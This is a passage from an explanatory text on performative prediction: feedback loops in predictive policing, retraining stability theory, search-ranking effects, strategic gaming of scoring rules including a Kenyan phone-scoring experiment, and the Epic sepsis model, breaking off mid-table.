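This is good evidence that the algorithm did not make arrests drastically more unequal than the analysts' maps did, but a moderate change could have gone unnoticed. In the Southwest division, Black people made up 70% of arrests in the analysts' squares and 76% in the algorithm's, and the 95% confidence interval for the difference is about −4 to 17 percentage points. Brantingham and colleagues acknowledge that they had no data on stops and searches and could not tell from the trial whether the police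 were already arresting too many Black and Latino people. As The Markup (2021) explains, PredPol's founders were arguing that their software was no worse than human analysts, who might have been biased themselves.

The trial was also poorly suited to detecting a feedback loop. Algorithm days and analyst days alternated at random in the same divisions, so anything officers recorded on one kind of day could be used in the next map of either kind. A loop that built up over months would have affected both kinds of day, and comparing them would not have revealed it. To detect it, the police would have had to assign some divisions to the algorithm and others to the analysts for the whole period, and keep their records separate.

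### Comparing PredPol with older methods in Baltimore

Jerry Ratcliffe, a criminologist quoted by the National Academies, recalls that before police had such software, sergeants sent extra officers to areas they thought were prone to crime. He argues that the software should be compared with that practice, not with an ideal or a city without policing. Many departments use hot spots policing, which concentrates patrols where recent crimes cluster but doesn't use PredPol's model of aftershocks.

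*A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (Semsar, Waters and colleagues, 2026) compared the two methods on Baltimore's crime records. The study simulated 300 days of patrols in eight settings, varying the number of officers, the types of crime, and whether residents reported any crimes. One officer in a neighbourhood had a 50% chance of detecting each crime, two had a 75% chance, and so on. Detected and reported crimes then went into the data for the next day's patrols.

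Hot spots policing had similar feedback loops. PredPol detected the largest share of crimes on average in seven of the eight settings. In six, it also had the smallest racial gap in police presence relative to crime. But its patrols became less evenly spread between neighbourhoods in all eight settings. With a version of hot spots policing that used at least a year of records, this happened in only three. PredPol's bias also grew faster on most measures, so its early advantage might not have lasted.

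The direction of the bias depended on the data. When the simulation used only aggravated assaults, PredPol shifted patrols towards Black neighbourhoods. When the simulation used all crimes, PredPol usually shifted patrols towards White neighbourhoods, and most of the neighbourhoods it over-policed, such as Canton and Mount Vernon, were White. *Unmasking Algorithmic Bias in Predictive Policing* (Barman and Barman, 2026) also found in simulations that the direction changed between years and between Baltimore and Chicago. Auditors who check only for over-policing of Black areas could therefore miss a feedback loop. They could also mistake one for an improvement, because the racial gap in Baltimore sometimes narrowed while patrols were moving from one group's neighbourhoods to the other's.

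Semsar and colleagues treated the police records as a complete list of crimes, gave every neighbourhood the same reporting rate, and assumed that patrols deter nobody. If patrols prevent as much burglary as Jabri estimates, their simulation probably overstates how fast bias grows for burglary.

### Looking for the loop in the records

To find a loop in a real department's data, an assessor needs to know how each incident entered the records and how much time officers spent in each area. In Los Angeles, officers logged when they entered and left a square on their in-car computers. An invented example shows what to look for:

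| Area and month | Patrol hours | Reported by residents | Discovered by officers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, January | 100 | 50 | 30 | 80 |
| A, June | 180 | 50 | 54 | 104 |
| B, January | 100 | 50 | 30 | 80 |
| B, June | 20 | 50 | 6 | 56 |

Recorded crime rose by 30% in A and fell by 30% in B entirely because patrol hours changed. Residents' reports did not change, and officers made 0.3 discoveries per patrol hour in both areas and both months. A model trained on the June totals would assign 65% of patrols to A, although the table gives no evidence that A has more crime.

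Real records will be harder to interpret. If patrols deter burglary in A, its residents will report less, and the total may hide the loop. If residents call more often when officers are nearby, reports will rise along with the incidents that officers discover. The assessor should therefore compare the records with a source that patrols do not affect, such as a survey of victims. If nobody logged patrol time, retraining the model without the incidents that officers discovered still helps. If the map then changes a great deal, the original depended heavily on where officers used to go.

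The most convincing check is to randomly leave some of the chosen squares off the officers' maps and compare what happens in them with what happens in the rest. Jabri could make a similar comparison only because the software happened to keep the old forecasts. The withheld squares would lose whatever protection the patrols would have given. At Jabri's estimate of about three serious crimes prevented per 1,000 squares, withholding 100 squares a week would lead to roughly one more serious crime every three weeks, or fewer if the officers spent the time somewhere useful.

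## Working out whether predictions change what they predict

A burglary forecast can prevent a burglary by bringing a patrol to the street. Traffic forecasts are also often self-negating, because drivers who hear that a road is clear switch to it and congest it. Other predictions are self-fulfilling, as when a bank's estimate of high risk leads it to charge a higher interest rate, which causes the borrower to default. *Actions Have Consequences* (2026) gives the example of insolvency, where a forecast may affect whether a company fails.

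An assessor can usually work out the likely direction of a prediction's effect by tracing the path from score to action to outcome. Sometimes this also suggests a remedy. Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026), in *Dissecting Performative Prediction*, note that the bank could make its predictions depend on the interest rate, which would separate the applicant's own risk from the effect of the rate. But the organisation often also needs to know how strongly the prediction affects the outcome, and whether retraining will make predictions and outcomes agree.

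### Whether a published forecast can come true

The economist Oskar Morgenstern argued in 1928 that accurate economic forecasting was impossible, because any influential forecast would change the economy. In 1954, Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, writing about prices, and Herbert Simon, writing about elections, replied that a forecaster could allow for the forecast's effect. *Performative Prediction: Past and Future* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) gives a simple version of this argument.

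Let *ŷ* be a forecast and *R*(*ŷ*) the outcome that follows once someone publishes it, both between 0 and 1. The forecast comes true if *ŷ* = *R*(*ŷ*). On a graph with forecasts along the bottom and outcomes up the side, forecasts that come true lie on the diagonal that rises from the bottom-left corner. Because outcomes lie between 0 and 1, the curve *R* starts on or above the diagonal at *ŷ* = 0 and ends on or below it at *ŷ* = 1. If *R* is continuous, meaning that a tiny change in the forecast never makes the outcome jump, the curve must meet the diagonal somewhere, so at least one forecast comes true.

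Suppose a traffic service predicts that a road will be *ŷ* full, and the road ends up 0.9 − 0.5*ŷ* full. A forecast of 90% leaves the road 45% full, but a forecast of 60% comes true. A service that used each result as its next forecast would predict 90%, 45%, 67.5% and then about 56%, gradually closing in on 60%. The forecasts converge because drivers respond to a one-point rise in the forecast by cutting traffic by only half a point. If they cut it by more than one point, each forecast would miss by more than the one before, even though a correct forecast would still exist.

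### A model and the data it produces

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2021), in *Performative Prediction*, extended this reasoning from a single public forecast to a model that scores many people. They write *θ* for the model's parameters, such as the weight it gives to each feature. The distribution map, *D*(*θ*), gives the distribution of features and outcomes that would result from using that model. If *ℓ*(*z*; *θ*) is the model's loss on a case *z*, its performative risk is

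PR(*θ*) = average of *ℓ*(*z*; *θ*) over cases *z* drawn from *D*(*θ*)

An ordinary test compares models on the same fixed data. Performative risk is a model's expected loss on the data that its own use would produce, and the model with the lowest performative risk is the performative optimum. A stable model only has to predict the data produced under its own use at least as well as any other model would, so retraining on that data leaves it unchanged.

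Perdomo and colleagues illustrate the difference with a biased coin. A feature *X* is either 1 or −1, here equally often. The model predicts that the chance of heads is ½ + *θX*, but the true chance is ½ + *μX* + *εθX*. The number *μ* measures how much *X* matters without a model, and *ε* measures how strongly the prediction moves the outcome towards itself. In the bank's case, heads could stand for default and *X* = 1 for the riskier applicants.

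Let *μ* = 0.2 and *ε* = 0.25. Before the bank has a model, 70% of the riskier group default, so the first model has *θ* = 0.2 and predicts 70%. Using this model raises the true default rate to 75%. Each retraining sets the next *θ* to *μ* + *εθ*, so *θ* rises to 0.25, then 0.2625, and approaches *μ*/(1 − *ε*), or about 0.267. The optimum is *μ*/(1 − 2*ε*), or 0.4.

| Model | *θ* | Prediction when *X* = 1 | True rate when *X* = 1 | Expected squared error |
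|---|---|---|---|---|
| First model | 0.2 | 70% | 75% | 0.190 |
| Stable model | 0.267 | 76.7% | 76.7% | 0.179 |
| Performative optimum | 0.4 | 90% | 80% | 0.170 |

The optimum has the lowest error even though it is overconfident. If the true rate is *p* and the prediction is *q*, the expected squared error is *p*(1 − *p*) + (*p* − *q*)². Predicting 90% when the rate is 80% adds 0.01 to the error through the second term. But an 80% rate is easier to predict than a 76.7% rate, which reduces the first term from 0.179 to 0.160.

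### Learning and steering

Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call these two ways of lowering the error learning and steering. Learning means predicting the current data better, while steering means moving people towards outcomes that are easier to predict. If *φ* is the model now in use and *θ* is a possible replacement, then

PR(*θ*) = loss of *θ* on *D*(*φ*) + (loss of *θ* on *D*(*θ*) − loss of *θ* on *D*(*φ*))

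The term before the brackets measures learning, and the difference inside them measures steering. If the bank is using the stable model, the optimum would have an error of 0.197 on the bank's current data, so an ordinary test would reject it in favour of the stable model, which has an error of 0.179. But deploying the optimum would change the data and reduce its error by 0.027, to 0.170.

That improvement means the default rate among the bank's customers rises from 76.7% to 80% in the riskier group and falls from 23.3% to 20% in the other. The overall default rate stays at 50%. The bank predicts better because it has widened the gap between the two groups' default rates, which can happen without anyone at the bank intending it.

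A team that tuned a warning system to minimise its error after launch could end up with weaker warnings and less prevention. If *ε* were −0.25 in the same example, a high prediction would make the outcome less likely, as the nurses' calls do. The stable model would have *θ* = 0.16 and the optimum about 0.133. The optimum would predict 63% for a group whose true rate would be 67%, compared with 66% under the stable model.

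One response is to choose a loss that rewards the desired outcome directly instead of rewarding accuracy, as Perdomo (2025) notes in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*. This makes the model an openly chosen policy. Fybish and Susnjak describe a dispute over whether to welcome predictions' influence on outcomes or counteract it. They cite the philosopher Donal Khosrowi, who finds neither position satisfactory because welcoming the influence may let values undermine a model's credibility, while counteracting it may lose real benefits. For example, if a hospital built its model to prevent readmissions, counteracting the model's influence would undo the reductions it was built to achieve.

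### When retraining settles down

The coin's predictions converged because each retraining closed three-quarters of the remaining gap. Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges to a single stable model whenever *ε* < *γ*/*β*, given conditions on the loss that define these symbols:

- *ε*, the sensitivity, limits how far the data move when the model changes. If two models are a distance *d* apart, the data they produce are at most *εd* apart. The distance between datasets is the earth mover's distance, the average distance one would have to move the cases in one to turn it into the other.
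- *β*, the smoothness, limits how much the slope of the loss changes when a case or the model's parameters change.
- *γ*, the strong convexity, is a minimum curvature. It ensures that the slope gets steeper by at least *γ* for each unit of distance from the best model.

The proof compares what happens to two different models after one round of retraining:

1. If the models are a distance *d* apart, their data are at most *εd* apart.
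2. At any given parameters, the slopes of the average loss on the two datasets therefore differ by at most *βεd*.
3. Each retrained model is at the lowest point of the loss on its own dataset, where the slope is zero. On the other dataset, the slope at that point is at most *βεd*.
4. A point at distance *r* from the lowest point has a slope of at least *γr*. The retrained models are therefore at most *βεd*/*γ* apart.

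If *εβ*/*γ* is less than 1, every round brings the two models closer together. If one of them is the stable model, which doesn't change between rounds, the other must approach it. After *k* rounds, the distance between them is at most (*εβ*/*γ*)^*k* times the original distance. For the coin, *γ* and *β* are both 2 if only outcomes can change, so *εβ*/*γ* equals *ε*, which is 0.25.

Retraining may not converge if any of the conditions fails. If *ε* is at least *γ*/*β*, each correction to the model may change the data enough to require another correction as large or larger. Without smoothness, a small change in the data can move the best model a long way. Without strong convexity, retraining can fail however small *ε* is. Perdomo and colleagues show this with a loss of *βyθ*, where *θ* must be between −1 and 1 and the outcome *y* always equals *εθ*. The loss is a straight line, so its lowest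 point is at one end. If *θ* starts slightly positive, retraining moves it to −1, then to 1, and it keeps alternating between the two.

The sensitivity condition also rules out sudden jumps in the data, like the one at the hospital's threshold for phone calls. No score can be right for the hospital's high-risk patients, because a score above 30% leads to a readmission rate of 20%, and a score of 30% or below leads to a rate of 40%.

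*The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) points out that thresholds like this are common in medicine and education. It cites Wisconsin's high-risk label as an example, although the label's effect on graduation is uncertain. The paper proves that an organisation can still reach stability by choosing at random among the models it has trained, no matter how people respond to them. The training method must have "no regret", meaning its average loss approaches that of the best single model in hindsight.

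The hospital could meet this requirement by retraining on all past months instead of just the last one. Suppose the readmission rate starts at 40% and falls to 20% when nurses call patients. The average is then 30%, which is not above the threshold, so the calls stop and the rate returns to 40%. This raises the average to 33%, so the calls resume. The scores settle near 30%, which is the correct average across months, while the nurses call every other month. The hospital then prevents an average of 10 readmissions a month, although calling the same patients every month would prevent 20.

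### Why a stable model may still be a bad one

A model is stable if an organisation that collects new data and fits a new model gets the old one back. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare this to an echo chamber, where nothing people hear challenges their beliefs. Stability is easy to check by retraining, but the check can't show whether a different model would have produced better data. Kehrenberg and colleagues explain that to establish that a model is optimal, an organisation would have to compare it with every other model on the data that each would produce.

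Even excellent calibration does not show whether predictions change outcomes. Perdomo proves that when predictions affect outcomes but not features, an organisation can always find predictions that are calibrated overall and within many chosen subgroups. It may have to randomise, as in the hospital example, but it need not assume that people respond smoothly. This result goes well beyond the 1954 argument, which proved that a correct forecast exists but gave no efficient way to find one.

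Perdomo then shows how poor such predictions can be. In his example, the chance of an event is one percentage point above the forecast when the forecast is 50% or less, and one point below it otherwise. Choosing at random between 50% and a very slightly higher forecast gives almost perfect calibration, but the squared error is about 0.25, the worst possible here. A forecast of 0% would make the event happen 1% of the time, and a forecast of 100% would make it happen 99% of the time, so either would have a squared error of only 0.01.

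Those two forecasts are equally accurate, but if the event is a death, one of them comes with a disastrous outcome. Performative risk is the same for both unless the loss includes how good or bad the outcome is. An assessor who hears that a model has stopped changing should therefore ask what happened to the people it scored.

Stability is more reassuring when predictions have little influence on what they predict. Perdomo and colleagues show that the stable model and the optimum are at most 2*Lε*/*γ* apart if the loss is strongly convex and changes by at most *L* per unit change in a case's data. Here *ε* measures how much the data shift when the model changes, and *γ* measures how strongly convex the loss is. When *ε* is small, retraining gives nearly the lowest possible prediction error, but this result doesn't establish whether a low prediction error is worth having.

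### What the theory leaves out

An organisation rarely knows the sensitivity *ε*. In the coin example, two observations are enough to calculate it, assuming a straight-line response and no other changes. The riskier group's default rate rises from 70% to 75% when *θ* goes from 0 to 0.2, so *ε* is 0.05/0.2 = 0.25. In the theorem, *ε* must also cover every pair of possible models, including ones nobody has tried, and many models do not meet the convexity condition. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner report later work that measures sensitivity by changes in the predictions instead of the parameters, which makes the theory easier to apply to neural networks.

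Using two slightly different models at once, each on a random half of the population, would reveal more than comparing one year with the next. *Partially Performative Prediction* (Lee and Zrnic, 2026) analyses a method that does this repeatedly, moving each time towards the version with the lower error. The method needs no description of how people respond. But it favours lower error whether that comes from predicting outcomes better or from changing them, so the bank could use it to reach the overconfident optimum without anyone noticing why the error fell. The comparison also fails if the halves affect each other, as drivers on the same roads do.

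The basic distribution map depends only on the current model, so using the same model again always produces the same distribution of data. In real populations, the effects of earlier models often persist. A borrower who defaulted because of last year's interest rate still has the default on file, and patrols keep returning to the same area because of old crime records. Researchers have extended the theory to such cases by letting the data depend on earlier models too, and Farina and Perdomo's result about random choice also holds there.

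Changes from outside also mix with the model's own effects. Lee and Zrnic represent the data at time *t* as

*Dₜ*(*θ*) = (1 − *αₜ*)*D*(*θ*) + *αₜPₜ*

where *Pₜ* is a distribution that the model does not affect and *αₜ* is its share of the data. This outside share makes retraining less likely to run out of control, because it multiplies the factor *εβ*/*γ* by 1 − *αₜ*. If the factor was 1.25 and 40% of the data came from outside, it would fall to 0.75, which is low enough for retraining to close in on the stable model. But the stable model itself now moves whenever the outside conditions change. In Lee and Zrnic's simulations with credit data, a larger outside share helped retraining when that share stayed the same and hurt it when the share's distribution changed at random. An organisation whose model keeps changing may therefore have a harmless loop in an unsettled market.

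A trial on part of the population can also mislead. *Performative Learning Theory* (Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues, 2026) considers an employment service that tests a model in Bavaria before using it across Germany. Jobseekers with high predicted risk get training, which changes how long they stay unemployed. In the worst case, people in the trial respond in ways that confirm the predictions, while people in the rest of the country respond in ways that contradict them. The paper derives limits on the resulting error and applies them to German employment records. The limits become looser as the service assigns more people to training, which makes what it learns about jobseekers less reliable. The limits allow for bad cases, so the actual error could be much smaller.

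### How large the measured effects are

Some of the clearest measurements come from online search. A search engine ranks pages partly by how likely people are to want them, but people also tend to click on whatever comes first. Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt (2024), in *An engine not a camera*, measured this effect with a browser extension that rearranged the results at random each time a participant searched. More than 80 people used it for their everyday searches over five months, making about 57,000 queries.

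Moving Google's top result down one place reduced its clicks by 42%, and moving it down two places reduced them by more than 50%. When the extension also added advertisements or shopping boxes, the reduction was 66%, averaged over queries where Google normally shows such items. The effect of ranking looked larger on Bing, but participants used Bing too little for a precise estimate. Position mattered more for queries with many possible results.

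The random rearrangement is strong evidence that position caused the difference. A search engine that treated every click as a sign of relevance would therefore count some clicks caused by its own ranking as evidence of what users prefer. But the 80 participants may not represent all Google users, and the experiment measured immediate clicks without retraining a ranking model on them. It therefore shows how strongly position affects clicks, which is one link in a feedback loop, but not how the loop would develop.

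Position appears to matter less for advertisements. *Performative Power* (2022) uses an estimate by Narayanan and Kalyanam, who found that the first advertising slot brought 0.0048 more clicks per display than the second. That is 21% more than the second slot's average of 0.0233, so an advertisement moved from first to second place would lose about 17% of its clicks. Outside online platforms, the estimated 30% fall in serious crime after a city sent officers its PredPol maps also measures performativity, though much less precisely. None of these figures is the *ε* in the retraining theorem, because each describes the response to one change, not the largest possible response to any change in a model.

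Such estimates can still show how much an organisation can steer people. Performative power is the largest average change in people's behaviour or data that a firm could cause by choosing a different action from a given set. A traffic service with millions of users has more of it than a small rival, and Hardt and Mendler-Dünner report a simple economic model in which two firms offering identical services have none. A firm without this power cannot steer people, so it can improve its predictions only by learning.

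Mendler-Dünner and colleagues designed their experiment with an antitrust case in mind. In 2017, the European Commission fined Google's parent company €2.42 billion for favouring its own shopping comparison service over rivals in search results. The Court of Justice of the European Union upheld the ruling in 2024. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner sketch how to apply the 66% figure to such a rival. Suppose 80% of the rival's visitors from search engines come through Google, and 70% of those arrive while the site is among the top two results. If the effect across those two positions is four-fifths of 66%, Google can influence 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.8 × 0.66, or about 30%, of the site's search traffic. If only 20% of the site's search traffic came through Google, the share would be about 7%.

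## Predicting how the people being scored will respond

A search engine can bring a page more clicks by ranking it higher, so the page's owner may rewrite it to raise its rank. People who know or guess how an organisation scores them have a similar reason to change the data it sees about them. This is one way a prediction can alter the data. An assessor can partly foresee such changes by asking who could change which features, how much effort or money that would take, and whether the change would affect the outcome the organisation cares about.

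### Goodhart's and Campbell's laws

The economist Charles Goodhart, writing about monetary policy in 1975, observed that a statistical regularity tends to break down once policymakers rely on it for control. In the same decade, the psychologist Donald Campbell argued more broadly that the more an organisation uses a social indicator to make decisions, the more people will corrupt it and the more its use will distort the activity it was meant to monitor. For example, a school whose funding depends on exam results might corrupt the results by altering some answers, and distort the schooling by no longer teaching music.

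Writers often merge the two laws into one slogan, which *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification* (Milli, Miller and colleagues, 2018) gives as "Once a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." The slogan is too strong, because exam results still contain information even though pupils study for them. It also covers several different failures. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) mentions studies in which children from homes with more books did better at school. If a school chose its pupils by the number of books at home, that number could mislead it in three ways.

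When a school uses the number of books in a home to judge interest in reading, one problem comes from selecting extreme cases. The home with the most books may belong to a dealer. If interest in reading and unrelated causes contribute equally and independently to the variation between homes, then in a home with 200 more books than average, interest in reading typically accounts for only 100 of the extra books. The school can detect this problem in its old records because it arises even when nobody has changed their behaviour.

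What determines how many books a family owns can also change. For example, a charity might give 100 books to every family in one district, without anyone trying to influence admissions. The school could correct for this if it knew about the gift.

Finally, parents can game the rule by filling an attic with books nobody reads. They had no reason to do this before the rule existed, so earlier records don't show it, and the school has to predict it from the incentives.

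### Who moves when the rule is public

Hardt and colleagues describe gaming as a contest between two players. The organisation publishes a rule, and each person then decides whether to change their features. The organisation wants to classify people correctly by the features they had originally. A person with features *x* chooses the new features *x*′ that give the largest value of

*f*(*x*′) − *c*(*x*, *x*′)

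where *f* is 1 for approval and 0 for refusal, and *c* is the cost of the change. People therefore move if approval is worth more to them than the cheapest way of getting it.

Suppose a lender approves everyone with at least 60 points, approval is worth 1 to an applicant, and gaining each extra point means giving up 0.1. An applicant with 53 points would give up 0.7 to gain 1, so raising the score is worthwhile. An applicant with 48 points would have to give up 1.2, so they don't try. Everyone within 10 points below the cutoff raises their score to exactly 60, because further points would gain them nothing. After launch, an assessor can look for a gap in the scores just below the cutoff and a cluster at or just above it.

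### Why a higher cutoff burdens qualified people

The lender's obvious response is to raise the cutoff. Suppose 1,000 applicants have scores spread evenly between 0 and 100 before any of them buys extra points. The 400 who start with at least 60 would repay a loan, and buying points does not make anyone more likely to repay.

| Cutoff | Approved | Approved but would default | Correct decisions | Average cost to a good borrower |
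|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 500 | 100 | 90% | 0 |
| 65 | 450 | 50 | 95% | 0.03 |
| 70 | 400 | 0 | 100% | 0.125 |

With a cutoff of 70, the lender makes no mistakes. But the 100 good borrowers with natural scores between 60 and 70 must spend an average of 0.5 on points that don't improve their ability to repay. Milli and colleagues note that creditworthy Americans already do something similar when they open extra credit lines to raise their scores.

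The last column of the table shows what Milli and colleagues call the social burden, which is the average minimum cost to a qualified person of getting approved. They prove that when an organisation raises its cutoff above the ordinary one to become more accurate, this burden always increases, assuming that it costs people more to raise their apparent likelihood of success by a larger amount. They argue that the best cutoff will often lie between the two extremes, which are 60 and 70 here. Above 70, both sides lose. A cutoff of 75 would exclude 50 good borrowers and raise the burden to 0.28.

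The burden is also unequal if some people find it harder to raise their scores. If each point costs one group 0.2, its members will raise their scores by at most 5 points. With a cutoff of 70, the lender turns away that group's good borrowers with natural scores below 65, and the group's average burden is 0.25, twice that of everyone else. Comparing approval rates may not reveal such a difference. *Addressing Strategic Manipulation Disparities in Fair Classification* (2022) reports simulations in which the same change cost Black people twice as much as white people. A model that selected the two groups at almost equal rates still placed a greater burden on Black people.

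### Telling gaming from improvement

Some people respond to a rule by becoming better qualified. Miller, Milli and Hardt (2019), in *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise*, define improvement as a response that raises the true outcome, and gaming as one that changes the prediction but not the outcome. For a whole population, the improvement caused by a rule *f* is

*I*(*f*) = average outcome after people respond to *f* − average outcome if they do not respond

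Miller and colleagues give the example of a software company that favours job applicants who have contributed to open-source projects, whose code anyone can use and change. If contributing makes people better engineers, the rule encourages applicants to improve. But good engineers may simply enjoy contributing, and then applicants who contribute more to please the company will be no better at the job. Past records could show the same correlation in both cases, so the company needs to know whether contributing actually improves engineers. Miller and colleagues prove that this difficulty is unavoidable, because any general method for designing rules that encourage improvement could also be used to work out the causal relations between the features and the outcome.

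Intuition is an unreliable guide to the effects of an incentive. Miller and colleagues cite evidence that rewarding employees for punctuality does not raise productivity, though it sounds as if it should. Removing every feature that doesn't cause the outcome is not a sufficient rule either, because a feature that isn't a cause can still encourage real improvement. An exam mark does not cause knowledge, but if studying is the easiest way to get a higher mark, a rule based on marks will still make people learn.

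To investigate, the company could tell applicants in a random half of cities that open-source work counts double, then give applicants everywhere the same supervised coding task. If contributions rise in those cities but performance on the task does not, the extra contributions are gaming. The company would have to test all applicants, because the rule also changes whom it hires. *Causal Strategic Classification* (2023) describes earlier research that used this kind of variation in rules, including past changes in published rules, but to predict quantities rather than to make yes-or-no decisions.

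"Gaming" describes the response from the organisation's point of view. The term covers even the good borrowers who buy points to reach a cutoff of 70, although they are only trying to get loans they would repay.

### The Kenya experiment

Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2025), in *Manipulation-Robust Prediction*, tested these ideas on 1,557 smartphone owners in Nairobi. Kenyan lenders often score applicants by how they use their phones. Regulations prevented the researchers from making loans, so they built an app that recorded phone use and paid people according to its predictions.

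In some weeks, the researchers paid participants regardless of how they used their phones, to record their normal behaviour. In others, the app rewarded one randomly chosen behaviour, for instance with 12 shillings (about 12 US cents) for each incoming call. The researchers used these rewards to measure how easily people could change each behaviour. In the final stage, participants could earn up to 1,000 shillings a week if the app predicted, for example, that they had a high income. Some saw only that offer, while others also saw the formula used for the prediction and a calculator for trying out different behaviours.

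The researchers assumed that changing a behaviour by an amount *d* costs a person *cd*²/2. If the rule pays *β* for each unit, the person gains most by choosing *d* = *β*/*c*. The standard rule for income deducted 0.395 cents for each text sent and added 0.625 cents for each call made. Since *c* was about 0.035 for texts and 0.48 for calls, the model predicted about 11 fewer texts a week but only about one more call. The manipulation-robust rule therefore cut the deduction for texts to 0.107 cents but lowered the payment for calls only to 0.542 cents.

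Some people are better at gaming a score than others, so the researchers could not adjust every prediction by the same amount. The person at the 90th percentile for this ability found it about twice as easy to change their behaviour as the person at the 10th.

The table shows the typical error in payments, measured against what each person should have received given their true characteristics:

| | Formula hidden | Formula shown |
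|---|---|---|
| Standard rule | $3.78 | $4.64 |
| Manipulation-robust rule | $3.71 | $4.13 |

Showing people the standard rule's formula increased its error by 23%. The robust rule's error with its formula shown was only 9.3% higher than the standard rule's error with its formula hidden. When both formulas were shown, the robust rule's error was 11% lower than the standard rule's (*p* = 0.021).

This is good evidence that anticipating gaming can help, because the researchers tested the rules on real people with money at stake. But the result combines several targets, and some of them, such as the number of texts a person sent in the first week, were measures of phone use. For income alone, the difference between the rules could easily be chance (*p* = 0.495). The phone records explained less than 3% of the variation in income, so even without gaming, a rule based on them would be only about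 1% more accurate than paying everyone the same amount. The model of behaviour was also better at choosing a rule than at forecasting the damage from gaming. It predicted an error of $7.78 for the standard rule when participants could see the formula, but the actual error was $4.64.

### What people know about the rule

Strategic classification usually assumes that people know the scoring rule and choose the best response to it. In *Incentive-Aware Machine Learning*, a survey of the field, Podimata (2025) acknowledges that people rarely have such complete information.

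The Kenyan participants who did not see the formula often guessed wrong about what it rewarded. High earners tended to make more calls and send fewer texts, but participants trying to look like high earners did the opposite on average, although these changes were small enough to be chance. Across all the targets, 61% of the estimated changes in behaviour were in the direction the hidden formula penalised. When participants could see the formula, 75% were in the direction it rewarded, but most individual estimates were imprecise.

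A forecast that assumes people respond perfectly may overstate how much they will game a hidden rule. It may also miss an unfairness, because people with a knowledgeable friend or a paid adviser can respond correctly while others waste their effort. Before launch, an assessor can ask a sample of likely applicants what they think the rule rewards and how they would respond.

### Four ways to respond

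Hiding the rule is the simplest defence, and it worked fairly well in Kenya. *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2020), an earlier version of the same study, cites a Colombian case that shows the danger of disclosure. After local officials learned the formula for social benefits, manipulation reached the equivalent of 7% of the national health and social security budget. But a secret rule can leak, and outsiders can work it out from its decisions. One swindler used 30 SIM cards to study a phone-based lender's approvals for several months, then took $30,000 in a day. Secrecy also prevents honest applicants from learning how to improve, and European law entitles people to meaningful information about the logic of automated decisions.

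Another option is to use only features that are hard to fake. Hardt and colleagues point out that a spammer who removes a malicious link from a message also removes the reason for sending it. Few features are this hard to fake, and dropping the rest can discard useful information. In Kenya, a phone's average battery level was among the best predictors of income or intelligence but was easy to change. Björkegren and colleagues found in simulations that giving easily changed features less weight worked better than excluding them. A feature that is expensive to fake may also be expensive to acquire honestly, which adds to the burden on poorer applicants.

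The organisation can instead model the response, as the Kenyan researchers did, but it then needs to know how hard each change is for people, which experiments can measure. In their online appendix, Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2026) repeated their estimates using only one rewarded week per person and got nearly the same difficulty on average. A lender could therefore use the method even if each applicant applied only once. Asking people to guess the difficulty is cheaper but less reliable. Rules based on guesses from a survey had about four-fifths of the predicted benefit for income and none for intelligence.

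Finding the best rule can also take an impractical amount of computation. Hardt and colleagues proved this for general cost functions, and *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) extends the result to rules that only have to be better than similar alternatives. In practice, an organisation can settle for a good rule, and Hardt and colleagues give an efficient method for some common cost functions. Wrong assumptions about behaviour are a more serious problem. The 2020 version of the Kenya study treats every change as gaming, so its method could discourage people from improving features that affect the outcome.

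The basic contest also leaves out the chance of getting caught, which *Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever* (2026) identifies as audit risk. Suppose the lender checks a random share *p* of approved applicants, cancels the loans of those who lied, and imposes a penalty *F*. Lying is then worth (1 − *p*) − *pF* instead of 1. If the lender checks 10% of approvals and the penalty is 4, lying is worth 0.5, so only people within 5 points of the cutoff will lie. A penalty of 9 would deter everyone in the example, but a penalty that high would be hard to defend if some errors were honest mistakes.

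Audits work best against false statements. In Indonesia, adding a question about flat-screen televisions to a census led people to under-report owning them by 16% in a later survey. An inspector could find an undeclared television by visiting the home, but one who visited the parents with the attic full of books would find every book they had declared. To detect this gaming, the school would have to test the children of a random sample of applicants, including some it would normally reject, and check whether the number of books still predicted how well they did.

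## Finding out how staff use the scores

A score has no effect unless the staff who receive it act differently because of it. They may ignore it, follow it without checking, or override it more often for some people than for others. Automation bias, the tendency to trust an automated suggestion over other evidence, can lead staff to act on wrong advice or to miss a problem because no warning appeared. Alert fatigue is the loss of attention that occurs when staff receive too many warnings, most of them false or unhelpful.

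In a Swiss trial that Behncke and others published in 2009, a random half of the caseworkers in several employment offices received a tool that suggested a job programme for each client. The tool compared programmes by their estimated effect on that person, so it avoided the mistake of targeting by risk. But the caseworkers could choose any programme and largely ignored the tool, as Liu and colleagues note, so the trial provides little evidence about whether the suggestions were good.

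### The Epic Sepsis Model

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and patients are more likely to survive if doctors treat it early. In 2018, the health-records company Epic Systems released a model that repeatedly scores each hospital patient's risk of sepsis from 0 to 100. Hundreds of American hospitals installed it.

*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) checked the model's scores from 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospitals, counting a score of 6 or more as an alert. Patients developed sepsis in 2,552 of these stays, and the model missed 1,709 of those cases (67%). It produced alerts in 6,971 stays (18%), but patients had sepsis in only 12% of the stays with alerts.

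The University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* gives the model's AUC as 0.63, whereas Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, said that Epic's analysis was not wrong but used a different definition. Epic counted cases that hospitals billed as sepsis and dated onset from when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The model therefore learned to predict when clinicians would recognise sepsis, which is a poor proxy for sepsis itself because clinicians miss some cases.

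Antibiotic orders were also among the model's inputs, so a high score could simply reflect a doctor's existing suspicion. Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, measured how much this mattered in 77,582 stays at the same hospital:

| Scores included | AUC |
|---|---|
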